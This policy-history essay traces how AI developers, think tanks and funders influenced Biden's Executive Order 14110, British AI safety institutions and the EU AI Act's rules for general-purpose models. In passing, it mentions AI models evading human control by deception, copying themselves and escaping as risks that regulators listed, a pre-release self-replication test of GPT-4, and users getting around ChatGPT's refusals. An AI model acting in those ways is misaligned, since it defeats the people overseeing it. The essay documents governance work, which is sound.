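Under Reed's guidance, the White House science office wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page statement of principles without legal force. It was published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and dealt with harms such as algorithms that unfairly decide who gets credit. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told it to write two years earlier. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy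 Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites both documents in its civil rights paragraph as steps it builds on. Elsewhere it directs NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI. The earlier work therefore explains the order's rules on discrimination and some of its safety guidelines fairly well, but it explains the reporting rule for the largest models less well.

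Work that predates the warnings isn't necessarily independent of the industry either. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, April 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the same White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. The Blueprint's emphasis on discrimination doesn't look like anything an AI investor would have asked for, but private money had already helped fund the office that produced it.

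Officials could then examine ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves. Steven Levy reported in Wired that Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden on a laptop in the Oval Office in March 2023. Biden met his outside science advisers about AI in April, according to a photograph caption in Jones (2023), *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*. That spring Reed also met Tristan Harris, a former Google designer turned critic of the industry, and two of Harris's colleagues. They told him that the new tools would soon exploit flaws in computer code instantly and could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI would disrupt American life. He had helped to set up Harris's organisation in 2018, so he already trusted these visitors.

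The first of the year's two open letters also came before the White House meeting. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The laboratories did not pause and no government made them, though the letter, the most demanding warning of the year, may have helped to make AI risk a respectable subject.

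### Altman's proposal to the Senate

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met with Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Governments seldom ask an industry so openly to influence its own regulation. But the companies' replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the ideas the officials used.

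Twelve days later Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Pressed for specific rules later in the hearing, he named three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would be based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), the agency could be American or global. Altman thought a threshold set in computing power would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on what a model could do.

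Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, made his own proposals before any witness spoke. He said that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, that they should be liable for harm, and that the most extreme uses might need a ban. He didn't mention licences. Most of the harms he described were already happening, such as voice cloning and housing discrimination, and his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. He did call one prospect "scary", a word he credited to Altman, one of the witnesses. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

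The other witnesses disagreed on what to do. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, wanted a safety review before wide release, which was close to what Altman wanted. Most of the 21 people who testified across the series of six hearings came from the technology industry, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026).

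Developers disagreed about licensing as well. In June, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A senator who wanted to follow the frontier developers' advice would have had to choose between them.

The second open letter, released by the non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May, avoided that disagreement. It was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did academics such as Bengio. Because the letter proposed no measures, no clause in any later law can be traced to it, and any influence it had was on what officials thought worth discussing.

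### Licensing and the funded fellows

In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that would require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI. Licensing wasn't on Blumenthal's list in May, so he added it in the four months after he heard Altman. Researchers who use process tracing look for this sort of change, and it would be good evidence that Altman caused it if he had been the only person proposing licences.

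On 19 April, almost four weeks before Senator Blumenthal's hearing, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico reported this in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND confirmed the email and said the request for secrecy was made because the document was not yet final. It is not known whether anyone in Blumenthal's office was among the 40 staffers.

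The same article described a third route. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of technology experts working in government. Its fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading on AI legislation, although Young's office said that its fellow dealt mostly with biotechnology. Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether this fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions.

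Open Philanthropy had many ties to the developers. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He exaggerated the industry's role, since the foundation was not an AI company and had its own long-standing interest in catastrophic risk. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it neither screened fellows for their beliefs about such risks nor directed them to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy wrote, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest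 in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity.

Zwetsloot also said that government needed in-house specialists partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering it. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, in which outsiders mostly supply labour to politicians who already agree with them, fits the fellowships better than the idea that fellows changed politicians' minds. A senator who was already worried about technology companies got someone who could help write a bill. The fellow may have affected which bill the senator wrote, but there is no public draft that would show this.

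Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that the developers would profit from such rules. He argued that regulations aimed at frontier models impose costs on rich companies but not on smaller ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Both could be right, because a small company would become subject to such a rule if it grew.

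Testimony from outside the companies affected some politicians. After hearing Alstott and others in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" implies that he was already afraid, so the testimony seems to have reinforced his view more than changed it. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

### From voluntary commitments to an executive order

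The White House moved faster. Reed's office worked with the companies on a list of possible commitments, and on 21 July seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted it. They promised to test models before release with outside help, protect the files that contain a trained model, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Critics called the promises toothless, and officials answered that this was what was possible in a month, although eleven weeks had passed since the meeting with Harris. The companies clearly influenced the wording, because the promises were voluntary and they could have refused any they disliked.

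Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its main requirement for frontier developers is in section 4.2, which, as Lawfare explained, relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The section applies to dual-use foundation models, which the order defines as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

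A company developing such a model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the finished model and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so the order probably didn't apply to any model then on the market, though it did apply to plans for larger ones.

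Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines had fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running continuously at full capacity would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. In practice, training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so it would take perhaps a month. The two thresholds fit together well enough that whoever wrote them evidently understood how companies train models.

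| | Altman's request in May | The order in October |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence from a new agency, which could withdraw it | No licence; developers report to the government |
| Threshold | Preferably what a model can do; computing power would be easier | 10^26 operations, until Commerce chose other criteria |
| Standards | Safety standards based on dangerous-capability tests | Guidelines from NIST |
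| Checking | Audits by independent experts | Developers report their own test results |

The order thus addressed Altman's subject but left out his main remedy, a licensing agency. The White House might have wanted everything he proposed and still have issued this order. A president can't create an agency with licensing power over private companies without Congress, whereas the Defense Production Act already allowed him to demand information from them.

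Until NIST had written its guidance, the federal order required developers to report any tests they had done on biological weapons, software attacks, the influencing of real or virtual events, and the possibility of "self-replication or propagation". The last item is unusual for a federal order and may have come from Altman, who had used the same example in the Senate. However, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit under the researcher Paul Christiano, had tested GPT-4 for that ability before its release, and OpenAI had published an account of the test in March. An official could have taken the example from that account rather than from Altman, although it would still have come from OpenAI.

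Much of the order deals with subjects that the developers' warnings did not cover, such as discrimination, privacy, workers' right to bargain collectively and the government's own use of AI. It also tells agencies to address the risks from "dominant firms' use of key assets" such as chips, cloud storage and data, which Microsoft and Google are very unlikely to have requested. The officials kept the Blueprint's concerns and added those of the people warning of cataclysm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, told Politico that the focus on cataclysm was "speculative science fiction".

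In Reed's own account, the developers played a small part. He said in the profile that the White House worried about home-made biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do", and that voice cloning kept him awake at night. Reed said in Fortune (2023) that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The article also reported that the president's science council and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. At one cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it couldn't. Officials who have just published an order have reason to present it as their own thinking, so these interviews are weaker evidence than a memo from May would be. But Reed did not hide the meetings with executives, and his fear of voice fakes matches what Harris had told him rather than what Altman asked for.

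Reed also said that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that if he hadn't already been worried he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film came out on 12 July, nine days before the voluntary commitments and well before the order. Fortune (2023) noted that the order was by then months in the making and that the president was alarmed before he saw the film. Altman's testimony also came before the order, but that timing alone is no more evidence that it caused the order than the film's release date is.

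### RAND and the reporting rule

In December 2023 Politico gave a different account of the origin of section 4.2. The opening of its report *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023), available on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, described researchers at RAND as "a driving force behind" the new reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, including $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until June 2022, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. Politico's newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) added that RAND faced a wave of concern from its staff.

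The best evidence is a remark Matheny made at an internal meeting in October 2023. He said RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He said this before the order came out, to people who were not supposed to repeat it, so he wasn't trying to impress the public, though he may have been trying to impress his staff. "Informed" could also mean anything from a minor contribution to writing the text. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that RAND later said Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if his researchers did the work. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role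 in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that a RAND spokesperson defended sharing research with policymakers as the organisation's purpose.

If Politico is right, the clause that matters most to frontier developers came largely from RAND, a think tank. Neither the view that developers' warnings shape regulation nor the view that regulators act on their own assessments fits this well, because RAND is not a developer and the officials relied on outsiders whose funder had personal and financial links to Anthropic. Those links don't show that Anthropic asked for anything, though some would say they turn RAND's advice into Anthropic's. Matheny and Moskovitz were both interested in existential risk before the company existed.

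The movement of people into government raises the same difficulty. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Matheny brought him in under a law that allows agencies to borrow academics, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it each month. The newspaper says he later pursued policies that Anthropic supported. Its main example is restricting chip exports to China, but Anthropic's letter backing those controls dates from 2025. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".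 He was hired at least eleven months before the May meetings, so Altman's testimony could not have shaped the views on AI he arrived with.

### The order's end and the American institute

The reporting rule ended when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through another order cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had begun collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but never finished it. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order endangered innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic had not withdrawn their warnings, so the change of president explains the repeal far better than any change in what developers were telling officials.

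In early November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on Biden's AI executive order. In April 2024 the institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) took his appointment as proof that the government was being infiltrated by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good and often prioritizes existential risk. It said Christiano believed in a "50/50" chance of human extinction from AI, but his remark was about the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. He had also led safety research at OpenAI before founding his non-profit, so the government's own capacity to assess models depended partly on expertise gained at a developer.

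In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to help American companies and assess national security risks, though he also complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

### London changes its emphasis

The British government had written about the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, before any developer's chief executive came to Downing Street to discuss it. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that ministers took seriously the risk from such an AI if its aims did not match people's. The idea had little effect at the time. On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which asked existing regulators to apply five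 broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law. It listed existential risk as an example of an improbable but severe risk that officials ought to monitor.

In April ministers gave an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce announced the month before. They based it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. At this stage its purpose was at least as much industrial as protective, since the government wanted Britain to have its own capability in large models and to adopt them widely and safely.

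Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May. They said in a joint statement that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", a phrase that British newspapers treated as new for Downing Street. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 12 June he said that the three men's companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. Within a week he had put Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, in charge of the government's AI taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards what he called God-like AI. By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

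Britain announced a summit on catastrophic AI risk only ten weeks after publishing a white paper that barely mentioned the subject. The meeting on 24 May can't have prompted the funding, which came a month earlier, but it could have prompted the change in the funding's purpose. That change is better evidence that developers set the agenda than anything in Washington's public record, though it has other possible explanations. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google at the beginning of May, and the extinction letter appeared between the meeting and the summit's announcement. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* remarked in passing that researchers linked to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks had come to "largely dominate" British work on advanced AI. If that is right, Sunak would have heard much the same from his advisers without meeting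 the three executives.

The government published its own view of the risks in late October, a few days before the summit. In a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, it covered bias, lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though it added that many experts thought one very unlikely. Both papers are genuine government assessments and more careful than the extinction letter. But they came nearly five months after Sunak had decided to hold the summit. Unless officials had early versions by June, the papers elaborated on a concern that the prime minister had already adopted.

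Unlike Altman, Sunak concluded from them that Britain should not "rush to regulate", as he put it in a speech on 26 October. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand, and said that the companies shouldn't be marking their own homework. His answer to both problems was a government institute that would learn what the models could do.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the main developers agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. Neither agreement was binding. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. Its senior staff later included Jade Leung,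 who had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at both OpenAI and DeepMind. As with Christiano in Washington, the government got its independent expertise partly by hiring the developers' former employees.

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Without a law, the institute depended on the companies for access. Reporters found in spring 2024 that most of the big developers had still not let it test their models before release, though several later did. That might have been a reason to legislate. Sunak's government had already moved a little in that direction in February, when it said that binding rules for the most capable systems would probably be necessary one day. But it wanted to understand the risks first, and it lost the election in July.

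Labour had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme, mentioned finding appropriate legislation but named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, still said that a law would come the following year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. In February 2025, after Trump took office, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with his administration and feared driving AI companies away. The same month, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its work. By June he was planning a larger bill, which needed more time because it would also address a bitter dispute over whether AI companies may train models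 on copyrighted work.

As of late 2026, no such law exists. The institute has still become a capable tester, and the models it has examined include Claude Mythos Preview. Developers kept warning of risks throughout these three years, and for part of that time the government was publicly committed to legislating, so a study that counts only new rules would miss cases like Britain. The reasons ministers and journalists gave for the delay concern investment, relations with Washington and parliamentary time, and have little to do with how dangerous anyone thought the models were. AI companies may have pressed for the delay in private, and the fear of driving them away gives them influence even if they don't ask for anything.

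### Dates and missing files

Altman can't have introduced Congress to licensing if Alstott had really taken the idea to 40 staffers by 19 April. American work on discrimination, British spending on large models and official British interest in existential risk all began before the May meetings. But nobody has published a version of section 4.2 from before May 2023, or a British plan from before 24 May for a summit on catastrophic risk. Either may have existed. If neither did, the warnings pass the hoop test for those two decisions, which means they remain a possible cause, but the test doesn't separate their influence from that of GPT-4, the open letters or RAND.

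The documents that could do that are mostly closed. The ideas that the four companies brought back after the 4 May meeting would show what they wanted when they thought only officials were listening. The successive drafts of section 4.2, and whatever RAND sent to the White House, might show who first wrote 10^26. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request Biden's White House papers until January 2030, and a former president can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office. Federal agencies have to answer requests sooner, which is how the Washington Examiner got the papers on Buchanan's hiring. Congress is exempt, so the 40 staffers' copies of Alstott's proposal will become public only if a staffer releases one. In Britain, departments can refuse requests about how ministers form policy, and they normally transfer their files to the National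 Archives after twenty years. The briefing that Sunak's officials gave him before he met the three chief executives may not be open until the 2040s.

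## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Most drafts of the European Union's AI Act are public, because the institutions released or leaked them. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected Parliament each amend the proposal, then settle on one text in closed meetings with the Commission called trilogues. The whole process took three years for the AI Act. The dated drafts show what the text contained before and after most of the developers' warnings.

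### Why the Act covers general-purpose AI

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. The proposal had no rules for models without a single use, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

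National governments took up the problem within months. That autumn 18 of them sent written comments on the first 29 articles, and Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, drafted amendments based on these and on its discussions with the other governments. The Council's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explained that a company may build general-purpose AI into its own product, and that the original developer may have little control over whether that product obeys the law. (The Council's later drafts have the same title and can be told apart only by date.) A week later the Council proposed exempting the developer. Under a new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would trigger none of the Act's requirements, and any company that gave the system a particular purpose would take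 on the duties.

France took over the presidency in January 2022. Its draft of 13 May deleted the exemption and gave some duties to developers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the pause letter, had been asking since 2021 for the Act to cover such systems, and its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (August 2022) made detailed suggestions for the new articles. The institute was independent of the developers, although its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round.

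In September, however, BSA, an American trade association for software companies, and other business groups objected to the inclusion of general-purpose AI. The American government joined them in October, calling risk-management duties for every provider "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" in a paper excerpted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

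The Council of the EU draft of 25 November 2022 kept general-purpose AI in the Act but delayed the requirements for it. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and adopted a further act specifying how they would apply. The governments' ambassadors had approved this text unanimously on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December.

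The warnings of 2023 therefore can't explain why the Act covers general-purpose AI. Officials had agreed to cover it months earlier, and their stated reason was to divide duties fairly between companies, with no mention of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute may have influenced France, though no published evidence shows what changed the French position. The large developers were asking for less regulation at the time.

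But the Council had agreed only that someone should write rules later. Parliament wrote actual duties after the release of ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In April 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and ten colleagues published a letter saying that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter and would write rules for very powerful AI. That month the AI Now Institute and dozens of researchers also urged Parliament not to exempt general-purpose AI. Some of them had dismissed the pause letter as a distraction from present harms, so legislators were hearing calls for regulation from people who disagreed about which risks mattered most.

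Parliament's committees approved their text on 11 May, five days before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and the full Parliament confirmed it on 14 June. Article 28b covered "foundation models" of any size, which it defined as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Altman's testimony and the extinction letter came too late to have prompted Article 28b. The pause letter came early enough, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic hadn't signed it.

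### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Perrigo (2023) obtained the record through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source told him that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI gave its views on that question in September, in a seven-page paper that the company says policymakers had requested.

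OpenAI made four main requests in the paper and suggested wording for several of them. It argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself. The French draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had reason to think people would misuse the system anyway. OpenAI pointed out that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. It wanted the exemption to go to developers that ruled out high-risk uses, assessed misuse periodically and took "reasonable mitigation measures". It also opposed a parliamentary amendment that would have made systems high-risk if people could mistake their text for human writing or their videos for footage of real people. The other two requests concerned safety updates and the scope of the rules on jobs and education.

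In his article, Perrigo compared these requests with the text Parliament had adopted six days earlier. That text, which he called final, was Parliament's position for the trilogues, and the Act changed a good deal before it was adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the developer rules out high-risk uses and manages misuse | No such exemption, but no high-risk status by default; a separate chapter sets duties for models |
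| Rely on labelling instead of treating realistic generated content as high-risk | Labelling, with a duty on developers to mark output so that machines can detect it |
| No new conformity assessment after changes made for safety | Not granted; the exception covers changes planned at the first assessment |
| Limit the job and education categories to uses with a material effect on people | A general exception for systems that don't materially influence decisions, with conditions |

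OpenAI got the main thing it wanted on the first point and much of what it wanted on the second and fourth. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said the exception for minor uses "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against putting the burden on general-purpose developers, however, so OpenAI's paper may have added little. The Council's draft of November 2022, two months after the paper, already spared systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, but the Czech presidency was also working from written comments by the member states. OpenAI's request about safety updates was the one most closely tied to how the company works, because it releases a model with restrictions and adjusts it as people use it. Legislators did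 not grant that request, although one would expect it to show OpenAI's influence if the company had been unusually influential.

OpenAI mostly offered reassurance in Brussels. The paper did not warn of catastrophe. It gave examples of harm such as deepfakes and hate speech, and its main concern was that a badly drafted law would cover harmless uses. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI staff met the Commission again and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. They said the company could adjust ChatGPT's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances, though researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals.

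Altman publicly called for licences in Washington on 16 May. Eight days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. The two positions are partly compatible, because he wanted licences for models above a threshold of capability and the disputed drafts could have covered GPT-3. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it supported Parliament's separate category for foundation models. Leufer said OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

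### How strict the duties became

By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected in November in a joint paper that soon leaked. They argued that the risks came from how people used AI rather than from the technology, and proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. Developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking it.

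France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites his move as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. In June 2023 O had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives complained that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the Act should regulate products, not models. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer with good access to the German government, made similar arguments. Journalists in Brussels attributed the two governments' resistance largely to these companies.

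The French case is more convincing because France changed its position. It had proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act in May 2022, in O's last days as minister. Eighteen months later, it had a promising model developer of its own and wanted the Act to leave those models largely alone. ChatGPT had also shown how valuable the industry might become, so France may have come to the same view without hearing from Mistral. Both companies warned that Europe would fall behind, not that AI would cause a disaster.

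The Spanish presidency sought a compromise. In a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, it promised "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice to fill in the details. It put the heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole Union. The presidency would presume that a model was capable enough if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order had set the same number 29 days earlier, so the order is the most likely source, though the presidency didn't explain the choice in the note. GPT-4's training used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have put it below the threshold.

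France, Germany and Italy still didn't support the presidency's approach a few days later, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. Yet the next version was stricter on models above the threshold. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, cut the threshold to 10^25, low enough to cover GPT-4 but probably no European model then available. It added adversarial testing (red-teaming) and reporting of energy use. A developer that didn't follow a code would now need the Commission's approval for its alternative. But the draft removed the duty to evaluate models below the threshold.

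The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after "3-day 'marathon' talks", according to the Council's press release, reposted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). The threshold stayed at 10^25. Under the final Act, the Commission "assesses" a developer's alternative to the code, whereas the draft had required the Commission's approval. Developers of smaller models have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, but the final Act omits Parliament's requirement that they all assess risks.

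European lobbying explains the light duties for smaller models fairly well, but the heavier tier is harder to attribute. Developers' warnings may have helped governments that opposed rules for models in general to accept rules for a few exceptional ones. The exceptional models were American, which also suited those governments. But if frontier developers had controlled the details, the threshold would hardly have fallen tenfold in eight days to cover OpenAI's main product. Nobody has published an account of who asked for the lower threshold.

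### Which risks count as systemic

The draft of 6 December listed systemic risks in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts and officials interpret an EU law. The list covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, along with discrimination and disinformation. The drafters attributed the list to unnamed "international approaches".

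The draft's sources can be identified from its wording. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Nearly all the rest follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of large democracies issued two days earlier. The G7 code reused passages from the voluntary commitments that seven developers made at the White House in July. The companies promised to look for cyber capabilities that could help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" and for a model's capacity to "self-replicate". Both expressions reappear in the G7 code and the EU draft, and they remain in the recital of the final Act.

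Independent drafters would not have arrived at the same phrases by chance, so the shared wording is nearly conclusive evidence that the list reached Brussels from a text that American officials had negotiated with frontier developers. It doesn't show who first wrote the words. White House staff may have drafted them and the companies may simply have agreed, and outside researchers had discussed several of these dangers for years. Warnings given directly to European officials may also have mattered little, since those officials could take the list from other governments.

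The list is also broader than the developers' version. The White House commitments briefly mentioned bias and discrimination, and the G7 added disinformation, privacy and threats to democratic values. The Act's binding definition is broader still and covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". Under that definition, officials could have treated discrimination as seriously as biological weapons, and they had to decide whether to do so when they wrote the code of practice.

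### Writing the code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models, in general terms, to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice gives the detail, and developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, a new department of the Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters in 2023. Almost a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, took part from September 2024.

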